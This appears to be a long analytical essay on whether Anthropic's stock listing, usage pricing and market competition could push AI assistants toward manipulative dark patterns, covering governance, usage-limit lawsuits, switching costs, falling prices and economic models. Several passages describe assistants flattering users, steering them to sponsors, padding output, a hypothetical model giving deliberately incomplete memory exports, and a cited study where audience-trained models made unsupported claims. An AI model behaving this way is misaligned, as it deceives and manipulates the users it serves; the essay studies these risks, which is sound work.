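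Anthropic's staff now have much more money tied to the share price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees surely own far more than recent ones. A 10% fall in the price would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Employees were the first to object to harmful changes at both Google and OpenAI, and at Anthropic they would now lose money if their objections disappointed investors. But Anthropic let staff sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign.

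Research on listed companies gives some support to the worry that they focus on the short term. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 American finance executives, and some 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industries, and found that the unlisted ones invested more and responded more strongly to new opportunities.

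Because companies that list may differ in other ways from those that don't, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew because the stock market happened to fall. Compared with those that withdrew, the companies that listed went on to produce less influential patents and lose skilled inventors, although they also hired new ones and bought technology from outside.

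In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan argues that critics have complained about short-termism for decades, and that if they were right, corporate profits should have suffered by now. They haven't, and investors keep financing young companies that lose money for years. Anthropic's offering fits that pattern, since buyers paid a record sum for a company that had made its first quarterly operating profit only that spring.

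None of these studies measured how companies treat their customers. A listing could encourage dark patterns by shortening a company's planning horizon, which makes them look more profitable, but this research can't show how much a listing would change a provider's choices.

### Who at Anthropic could stop a manipulative design?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. They can reject a profitable design because it would harm users, but they don't have to, since they decide how to strike the balance. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not users, sue over that balance. The stated purpose doesn't mention advertising, so Anthropic could start selling ads without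 rewriting it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has some power over the board. Anthropic says the Trust elects a majority of the directors, but according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), it chooses only three of the seven outright. Shareholders choose another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

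To stop a manipulative design, the trustees would have to find out about it, object, and threaten to replace directors. They might well do that if Anthropic started selling ads, which everyone would notice. It is hard to imagine them doing that over the wording of an upgrade offer, especially since the company seeks trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

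NPR reports that shareholders can also dissolve the Trust by majority vote if all seven founders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could ally to neutralise it in a dispute over safety, and Mowshowitz also concludes that together they can overrule it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that outside shareholders who wanted to defend the Trust in court would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before the case and throughout it. Very few investors could afford a stake that large.

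The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are Anthropic's chief executive and president. They could forbid or approve a manipulative design, and outside investors could not vote them out for either decision. At the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, but he was talking about how fast it trains and releases models.

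Google is a discouraging precedent. Larry Page and Sergey Brin still held a majority of the votes in its parent company in 2019, when a revenue shortfall led to the code yellow. Google had also put the motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as Ortutay recalls. Founders with voting control can protect a company from its investors, but that does little good if they let their managers set ambitious revenue targets.

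Sharma suggests asking who can make an AI company miss a revenue target. Anthropic has people who could do so over dangerous capabilities. A specialist team examines each new model for abilities that could help hackers, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessments are adequate. These checks could delay a model that was too good at hacking, but they aren't designed to catch a misleading subscription page. To stop one, Anthropic would need someone with the authority to withdraw a design even after a successful A/B test, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode.

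### What investors get to see

A company's managers pay close attention to the numbers that investors follow. Anthropic's prospectus contains no advertising plan, and 极客公园 found no figures in it for daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers. Investors therefore can't react to a fall in daily use. The absence of these figures is probably a better safeguard against flattery and teasers than anything in the company's legal structure, but it lasts only until investors ask for them.

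Anthropic does report how much its existing customers increase their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The figure excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers, but for businesses it works rather like an engagement metric in dollars. It rises when Claude becomes more useful to them, and it would also rise if Claude used more words to do the same work.

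### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Under the reorganisation it completed in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints its entire board, which formally gives the foundation more control than Anthropic's Trust has. OpenAI began testing ads less than four months later. A legal form that permits a company to put its mission first evidently doesn't determine how the company earns money.

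The difference in customers matters more. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, close to what OpenAI expects for the whole year, but mostly from businesses. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's weekly users don't subscribe, so it needs another way to pay for their replies. Anthropic therefore disproves the claim that every large provider must sell ads, but it has not shown that a provider with OpenAI's audience could manage without them.

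NPR reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 for a stock market listing, shortly after Anthropic, and that Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. The listing is now planned for 2027, but OpenAI is already preparing for investors' scrutiny, with Brockman's memo making expected revenue the main measure.

Anthropic does not immediately need cash. It had $132 billion in June and has since raised nearly $118 billion more from new shares and a private sale. But it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, as Rijo reports, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If business customers cut back, ads in Claude would do little to cover a shortfall of that size. Managers looking for extra income would be more likely to seek it first from customers who already pay.

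### Dark patterns that don't need ads

Usage fees reward padded output, and agents make the padding harder to spot. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work on a task for hours, running tests and rewriting files. 极客公园 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, business users without Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those with it cost about 20 times as much. A finance department will notice a bill of nearly $1,500 but can't easily tell whether a fourth round of tests was sensible caution or a waste of money.

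A shortage of computing power protects these customers for now. Anthropic says that demand exceeds its capacity, so needless output for one customer uses computing that it could have sold to another. That protection will weaken if its contracted data centres give it spare capacity. Customers' complaints about cost also discourage needless output. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back, and predicts that Anthropic will concentrate on making Claude Code cheaper to run. Buyers can protect themselves by comparing what the same finished task costs with rival models. Nobody seems to have shown that any provider pads its output on purpose.

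Anthropic has already responded to complaints of this kind. In September it released models meant to address criticism of cost and needless refusals, promising 85% fewer interruptions to medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Commercial pressure probably helped most users in this case, provided the safeguards still catch dangerous requests.

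The same shortage puts people on flat subscriptions in a weaker position, because lowering their usage limits frees computing that Anthropic can sell to businesses by the unit. A limit is not a dark pattern in itself, since no company can offer unlimited computing for a fixed price. A limit becomes a dark pattern when people buy a plan because they misunderstand how much they will get, and the provider gains from it.

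In a proposed class action filed on 14 June 2026, subscribers alleged that Anthropic's Max 5x and Max 20x plans gave far less than five and 20 times the usage of cheaper plans, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. Engadget covered that suit the next day and a new one in September, in Tate (2026), *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*. Anthropic asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the subscribers' case, arguing that they had ignored its actual promises and that it had never promised fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

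The allegations are unproven, and Anthropic's defence could succeed in court without settling whether the plans mislead people. If the allowance on the cheaper plan falls by half, the allowance on a plan with 20 times as much also falls by half, while that plan's name and price stay the same. A subscriber who took "20x" for a fixed quantity would have bought something different from what they expected. According to 极客公园, Anthropic warned investors that it has changed usage limits before and may do so again, and that some changes have led to accusations of misleading disclosure.

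Limits also create opportunities for upgrade prompts. Telling someone on Monday that they have used most of the week's allowance helps them plan, but waiting until they are halfway through an urgent report and then offering a more expensive subscription as the only way to finish it exploits their situation. Both prompts could use the same wording, so an auditor would have to record when they appear. No public evidence shows that Anthropic times its prompts to exploit users in this way.

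A subscription business has the most obvious motive to manipulate customers when they try to cancel, since each month's delay brings in another payment. Anyone can test for this by opening a new account and comparing how long it takes to subscribe and to cancel. Usage limits are harder to test from outside because Anthropic can change them from week to week. It could remove most of the doubt by publishing each plan's allowance in fixed units and giving notice before reducing it, but it would then have less freedom to move scarce computing to the customers who pay most.

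## Leaving an assistant: switching costs, falling prices and self-hosting

A subscriber who feels misled about usage limits can sue, but canceling and switching to another assistant is much easier. The quantity s in the earlier inequality is the share of users who leave, out of those who notice that something is wrong. The closest thing to a public test of s came in early 2026, when activists tried to persuade people to abandon ChatGPT.

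### The QuitGPT boycott

The campaign, called QuitGPT, began in early February as a political and ethical protest, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. It spread through Reddit and Instagram and asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and use another chatbot. The dates suggest that ads did not drive people away, since OpenAI only began testing them in ChatGPT on 9 February.

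Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI took its place in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *QuitGPT* (Tech Newsday, 2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, and that Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. By Monday, Claude was the most popular app on American phones (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

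Advertising probably played a small part. Earlier in February, Anthropic had promoted its ad-free promise in a Super Bowl commercial, which raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*. ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* cites estimates that Claude's mobile app had about 5 million daily users at the start of the month and 11.3 million on 2 March. If the two sources count the same users, the commercial explains less than a tenth of the increase. The ad-free promise may explain even less, since the commercial would also have reached people who don't mind ads but had never heard of Claude.

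The number of people who left ChatGPT is much harder to establish. A fourfold jump in uninstalls means little without the starting number. QuitGPT's own figure in early March was 2.5 million, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* says this combined people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or only shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

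Those numbers allow a very rough guess at s. Suppose a tenth of ChatGPT's users heard about the contract (an invented figure) and all 2.5 million people really left. Then s would be just under 3%. The earlier example assumed that half of those who notice a manipulative design leave. In that example, the design raises the provider's margin by a tenth and the provider looks 12 months ahead. With s at 3% instead, the design would be profitable as long as fewer than about 28% of users noticed it.

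The guess could easily be too high or too low. The campaign's total leaves out people who left without telling anyone, and users may react more strongly to being cheated themselves than to a military contract. But what people say about boycotts is an even worse guide. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites an Ipsos survey in which 56% of American consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that took a political stance they disagreed with.

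### Whether the change lasted

Claude kept most of what it gained. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4% in August. Its downloads in August were 57% below their March high, but many of the people who had installed it were still using it. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's share of worldwide web visits to chatbots rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October.

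The boycott can't explain all of that growth, because Claude kept growing for months after the boycott had left the news. Most of the new users also don't seem to pay. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports card data showing about 75% more paying consumers in mid-May than in January, while Claude's daily American app users grew roughly twelvefold over the same period.

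ChatGPT lost market share both in the United States and worldwide, though its total audience grew over the year. Its daily users on American phones fell 12% between January and May. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that they had already been falling for four months by February, and that since August 2025 ChatGPT's share of daily users had dropped from 57% to 42% in the United States and from 73% to 57% worldwide. Most of that share went to Gemini, which Google had put in front of Android and Search users. Google had signed no such contract in February. ChatGPT still passed a billion monthly app users worldwide in May, according to Sensor Tower (2026). *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes how QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, by then over OpenAI's power and ambitions.

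### Adding a second assistant

Many people who started using Claude kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia estimates that 65.8% of Claude's American app users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers. Only 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude.

Both percentages describe the same group, people who use both apps, so they imply that ChatGPT had about 18 times as many users as Claude. In Apptopia's own daily figures for April, the ratio is about three. The difference may arise because the overlap includes anyone who opened the app during the month. It is plausible that most Claude users keep ChatGPT and few ChatGPT users try Claude, but the exact percentages are weak evidence.

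Older data show a similar pattern. The venture capital firm a16z found that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider's assistant, and that only 9% of consumers paid for more than one subscription among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. The minority who use more than one assistant are unusually well placed to catch a biased answer, because they can ask two assistants which running shoes to buy and compare the answers. They can also punish a provider by gradually using its assistant less, without cancelling anything.

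Software developers mix models far more. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of the developers used both open-weight and closed models. Services such as OpenRouter pass requests to hundreds of models through a common programming interface, so a developer can often try a rival by changing the model's name in a line of code. Checking that the product still behaves properly afterwards takes more work.

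Even there, customers don't switch models quickly. Google led OpenRouter in weekly requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, overtook it on 3 August 2026. Google's traffic had tripled over the year, while DeepSeek's had grown more than twelvefold. DeepSeek took the lead by attracting new work much faster, which mostly didn't require customers to leave Google.

### Heavy users stay and casual users drift away

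Apptopia groups people by how often they use chatbot apps of any kind. The heaviest users made up 8.5% of its sample in April. Almost none of them stopped using the apps from one month to the next, compared with half of the lightest users. About a quarter of those who had stopped came back each month.

This is churn from chatbots altogether, so it doesn't measure s directly, but it affects how much a provider has to lose. If half of casual users disappear every month whatever the provider does, they stay for two months on average. Assuming, as before, that a manipulative design raises margin by a tenth and half of those who notice it leave, the design is profitable as long as fewer than 10% of casual users notice. For customers who would otherwise stay a year, the limit was 1.7%. Some casual users come back, which narrows the gap somewhat. The provider still has the least reason to treat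 occasional users well, and they are probably mostly on free plans.

Retention figures are harder to interpret for heavy users, who may stay because the product serves them well or because they have too much invested to leave.

### What makes leaving harder

A user can close an account in minutes, but rebuilding what was in it can take much longer. An assistant with a record of the user's job, family, writing style and past corrections gives better answers, so a new one will be less useful until it has the same information. Moving uploaded files and reconnecting email or calendars adds to the work. Employees often have no choice, because their employer signed the contract and it stays in force even if one of them stops using the assistant.

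Being the default helps an assistant reach people who never actively choose one. Google can offer Gemini through Android phones, Gmail and Search, which Apptopia thinks could limit competitors' growth. But wide distribution doesn't guarantee that users will stay. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000, before Microsoft merged it into its app for businesses.

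For users who are emotionally attached to an assistant, that attachment may be the strongest reason to stay. People who mourned GPT-4o could not have taken it to another company, because only OpenAI could run it.

### Moving a memory from ChatGPT to Claude

Rivals have an obvious interest in making departure easier, and two of them have built tools for it. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a process that works roughly like this for someone leaving ChatGPT:

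1. The user copies a prompt written by Anthropic and pastes it into ChatGPT. It asks for everything ChatGPT has stored or learned about them, including instructions about tone, personal details, projects and corrections, in their own words where possible.
2. ChatGPT lists these memories in a block of text, which the user copies.
3. In Claude's settings the user selects "Start import", pastes the text and clicks "Add to memory".
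4. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

This takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation between the companies, but it depends on ChatGPT giving a full answer. In its prompt, Anthropic tells ChatGPT not to summarise or omit anything and asks whether the list is complete, but the user has no easy way to check. A provider that wanted to keep its customers could train its model to give incomplete answers to such requests, and the omissions would look like ordinary errors.

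The import transfers facts about the user but not the conversations. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, because its memory is designed mainly for work. An engineer who moves a list of programming preferences will lose little, but someone who has spent a year talking to ChatGPT about a divorce may find that Claude drops the details they wanted it to keep, though they can add them back by hand.

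Gemini's tool goes further by importing entire chat histories as well as memories, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The user requests an export from ChatGPT or Claude, downloads a compressed file and uploads it to Gemini, where they can continue old conversations. Each file can be up to 5 gigabytes, and the process may take a day. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including to train its models, so people who switch this way give a second company years of private conversation in exchange for convenience. The tool isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although people there have a legal right to take their data elsewhere.

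### How fast prices are falling

Cheaper computing eases the need for revenue. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen, but estimates of how fast differ enormously.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a fixed score on six benchmarks, and found that it fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that they halve only every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-market models. The table converts some of these results to yearly rates.

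| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold |
| Mozilla | Cheapest model in GPT-4's class | About 3-fold |
| Du | Economy models | About 1.9-fold |
| Du | Mid-priced models | About 1.6-fold |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each estimate holds constant. Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, which drops whenever a small new model reaches that score. Du's slower rates leave out much of what buyers gained, because an economy model in 2026 is far better than one in 2023. Epoch AI also cautioned that its fastest declines were recent and might not continue.

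A provider's total bill can still rise. Epoch AI explains in a separate analysis that models learn to do harder tasks partly by producing longer chains of reasoning and using more tools, and that providers bear this cost on every task, unlike the cost of training. If the cost per token (a word or part of one) falls by 90% but a job uses 50 times as many tokens, the job costs five times as much. People also use chatbots more. Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier.

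At Anthropic, cheaper replies would also leave untouched the larger bill, for developing future models.

### The cost of a chat and the revenue from an ad

ChatGPT's advertising brings in about 21 cents per user per month. If a user has 20 chats a month (an invented figure), ads earn about one cent per chat. Suppose each chat contains five replies of roughly 300 words, or 2,000 tokens in total. The prices below come from Live in the Future, a technology site.

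| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the replies | Left from one cent of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $60 | 12 cents | −11 cents |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $15 | 3 cents | −2 cents |
| GPT-5 nano, 2026 | $0.40 | 0.08 cents | 0.92 cents |

A model also has to reread the conversation before each reply, which comes to nearly 5,000 tokens here. *Open-Weight Models in 2026* (Inferse, 2026) lists Llama 4 Scout, a cheap open-weight model, at ten cents per million tokens, so the rereading adds only 0.05 cents. These are all list prices, which normally include the seller's profit, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower.

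On these assumptions, ads pay for a chat if the model costs less than about $5 per million tokens. In 2023, no realistic amount of advertising would have covered the cost of GPT-4. Ads can now pay for a small model several times over, so a free service no longer needs to extract more revenue from its users to cover the cost of generating replies. Further price cuts would hardly matter, because they could save less than a fifth of a cent per chat.

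The same arithmetic gives a provider a reason to send free users to its cheapest model. That is fair enough if the provider says so openly, but switching someone to a weaker model while they believe they have the better one would be a dark pattern. Long tasks change the calculation again, because a research job that produced 100,000 tokens would cost four cents even at GPT-5 nano's price, and $1.50 at GPT-4o's.

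### Running a model yourself

People who don't trust any provider can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own machine. No one then earns money from an extra message or a favourable mention of a product.

People who switch to open-weight models no longer give up much ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a proprietary model first matched it on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

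The gap is wider for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Few people need either ability for everyday tasks such as planning meals.

Hardware is a much bigger obstacle. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 44 high-end 32-gigabyte gaming graphics cards, so households have to use smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single consumer card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. A year-old frontier model is good enough for most everyday questions, so somebody with a powerful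 gaming computer already has a workable alternative, though somebody with only a phone has a much poorer one.

Open-weight models mainly serve developers and businesses. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will spread most in repetitive automated work and companies' back-end systems. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but these models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The developers complained most about computing costs (27%), followed by security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. If professionals find hosting troublesome, very few free ChatGPT users are likely to host their own models.

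Third-party hosts remove most of that nuisance by running open-weight models on their own computers and selling access. Customers can use a model too large to run in any home without depending on the company that trained it. Eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. That month DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Its customers could in principle switch to another host of the same model, which users of a closed model can't do when its price goes up. For consumers, QuitGPT recommended Gemini and Claude, along with assistants it described as more private or open-source, such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, according to Euronews (2026).

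But a host also needs revenue, and can add instructions that favour a sponsor. The open-weight models in the payday-lender tests nearly always followed such instructions. Even a private copy with no instructions keeps the tendencies it learned in training, as Mistral 7B did when it presented itself as a friend in DarkBench. Self-hosting removes the provider's reason to make those tendencies worse. It also lets people keep a model they like for as long as their hardware works, and no company can make that copy more flattering.

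## Does competition reward honest or manipulative assistants?

Few people will run their own model, so most users depend on rival companies to offer them something better. The simple case for competition is that providers stay honest for fear of losing users who notice manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in February 2026, after Anthropic released commercials mocking chatbots that slip advertisements into conversation. In a post quoted in *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, he wrote that OpenAI would never run ads like that: "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that."

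Users can switch assistants. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) puts ChatGPT's share of assistant users at 46.4% on 31 May 2026, down from more than half at the start of the year. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new users still using Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Neither figure shows that honesty attracted users, since they may have preferred Claude for coding.

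In the earlier inequality, competition raises s, the share of users who leave when they notice manipulation, but a price war also reduces the profit lost with each departing user. In the first example, a design that added 50 cents to a monthly margin of $5 was profitable if fewer than 1.7% of users noticed it. If competition halves the margin to $2.50 and the design still adds 50 cents, the limit rises to 3.3%. It returns to 1.7% only if everyone who notices leaves, instead of half of them. Lower subscription prices alone therefore increase the incentive to manipulate users.

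### Why an honest rival may keep quiet

Companies sometimes prefer not to tell their rivals' customers what those customers have missed, even though an honest company seems to have every reason to tell them. Gabaix and Laibson worked out when this happens in their 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which they didn't think about when they booked and which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, where Hilton just breaks even. A rival chain called Transparent could charge $100, make the extras free and warn the public about Hilton's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi.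 If the guest values that inconvenience at $10, the stay costs $90 in all, which is still less than Transparent's price, so the campaign wins Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The trick works only while enough guests are unaware, because their spending on extras subsidizes everyone's room. If 60% are unaware, the extras bring in an average of $12 per guest and the room costs $88. Informed guests then pay $98, counting $10 for the trouble of avoiding the extras, which is still less than they would pay at Transparent. Unaware guests pay $108. If only 40% are unaware, the room costs $92 and informed guests pay $102, so they choose Transparent. The trick therefore works only if the share of unaware guests exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10 ÷ $20, or 50%.

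An assistant that secretly favours sponsors could work in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $2 per user per month to run and earns $2 a month by steering each unaware user's shopping. If nearly everybody is unaware, the provider can offer it free, while an honest rival has to charge $2. A user who learns about the steering can ask for a neutral comparison before buying. If that takes 50 cents' worth of effort a month, the free assistant is still the better deal, so the honest rival has no reason to spend money telling users about the steering.

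Assistants easily meet the first condition. In this example, more than 25% of users must be unaware, and about four in five people in the book-shopping experiment reported no bias when a chatbot pushed sponsored titles. The second condition, that informed users can protect themselves with little effort, holds for some designs. In one set of tests, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. But users have no equally simple defence against an assistant that describes four novels flatly and the fifth with enthusiasm.

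The third condition is that the provider passes its hidden income on to users through a lower price. If steering earned only 20 cents per user, the assistant would have to cost about $1.80. With 50 cents added for the effort, the total for an informed user would be about $2.30, and the honest rival would win. If the provider instead keeps the hidden income as profit or spends it on research, users get no discount in return, and a rival gains more by exposing the practice.

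Hiding prices can also stop working as customers gain experience. Suppose a hotel guest faces the same extras on 12 visits and pays for them on the first nine before learning to avoid them. Hotels can then keep hiding the price only if more than two-thirds of guests start out unaware, up from half. If guests learn after three visits, revenue from the extras no longer covers a discount large enough to keep informed guests. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They also expect companies to invent new fees as customers learn the old ones. Users of an assistant have less to learn from, because a biased recommendation doesn't show up on a statement the way a bank fee does.

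### When companies compete for attention

Free assistants also compete for users' time. In *Addictive Platforms*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model companies that offer a free service and earn more the longer people use it. Each company chooses how addictive to make its service. They define a more addictive service as one that gives users less overall benefit but makes each additional minute harder to resist. Users see how addictive each service is, decide which to join, and then divide their time among them.

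Competition has two opposite effects on how addictive companies make their services. A user with several services can easily do without the worst of them, so each company has a reason to make its own less addictive. But a company can also take time from its rivals by making its service harder to put down. Suppose someone has an hour to spare each evening and would happily spend all of it on one app. The company that makes it gains nothing by adding cliffhangers. If a second app arrives and the two split the hour evenly, each company can add cliffhangers to try to turn its 30 minutes into 40. If both do, they end up with 30 minutes each again, and the user has two worse apps.

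In the paper's example, a user who spends attention *a* on a service gets a benefit of 1 − e^(d − a), where *d* is the service's addictiveness, and loses 0.5 for each unit of attention. A user of one service with no addictive features would spend about 0.69 units on it. The table shows the results for a user with less than 0.69 units available and a user with more.

| Time available | Companies | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
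|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Two | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Competition harms users who are short of time, because companies can gain more of that time only by taking it from each other. Users with time to spare benefit from competition, because a sole company would exploit them until they were about to quit, and a second company gives them an alternative.

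These results change with the revenue model. If companies charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention, they choose no addictive features, however many rivals they have. This favours subscriptions, but Ichihashi and Kim also find cases in which users are better off with free, somewhat addictive services, because a subscription price can take away more of the benefit. Their model also leaves out the risk of losing subscribers who haven't formed a habit, which is a large part of why a real subscription service might want to be addictive.

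ChatGPT's free plan comes closer to the attention model, but only where an ad earns more than the reply costs. Its message limits also weaken the incentive for addictive design, because OpenAI gains little from trying to keep users talking once they run out of messages. Ichihashi and Kim find that when companies compete, a strict enough limit on each service can remove this incentive, but a limit on total screen time can't. OpenAI presumably limits messages to save computing, and it could relax the limits as computing gets cheaper.

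The number of services people use also matters. If each user could join only one, competition would eliminate addictive features, because companies would have to attract users before they could keep them talking. Most ChatGPT users don't use another large assistant, but this is less reassuring than it seems because they do use TikTok, YouTube and messaging apps. An assistant that people open for company in the evening competes with all of those. It doesn't compete with them when someone is fixing a spreadsheet, because that person has a task to finish.

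*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of how competitive pressure to be addictive could spread. If Instagram's rivals became better at prolonging visits but worse at attracting new ones, Instagram's best response would be to become more addictive too. An assistant could face the same pressure from social networks even if no other assistant were manipulative.

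The model assumes that users can judge a service before they join, and this is the assumption that fits assistants worst. Flattery and selective recommendations are hard to recognise even during a conversation. If users can't tell which assistant is more manipulative, they can't choose the better one. In this model, competition then loses its good effect, but companies still have an incentive to take users' time from rivals.

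### Models trained to win an audience

Both theories assume that a company decides how to treat its customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a language model could become deceptive simply because developers trained it on whichever outputs won. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

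For each of 1,024 training items per task, a model wrote competing versions of the message. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou tried two ways of training on these responses. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate only the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict each person's comments. This could teach it which parts of a message had worked.

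The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the original product description, biography or article didn't support. The table shows the results for the models trained with text feedback, which won slightly more often on average.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
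|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description never mentioned silicone. The models made unsupported claims like this despite instructions to stay truthful.

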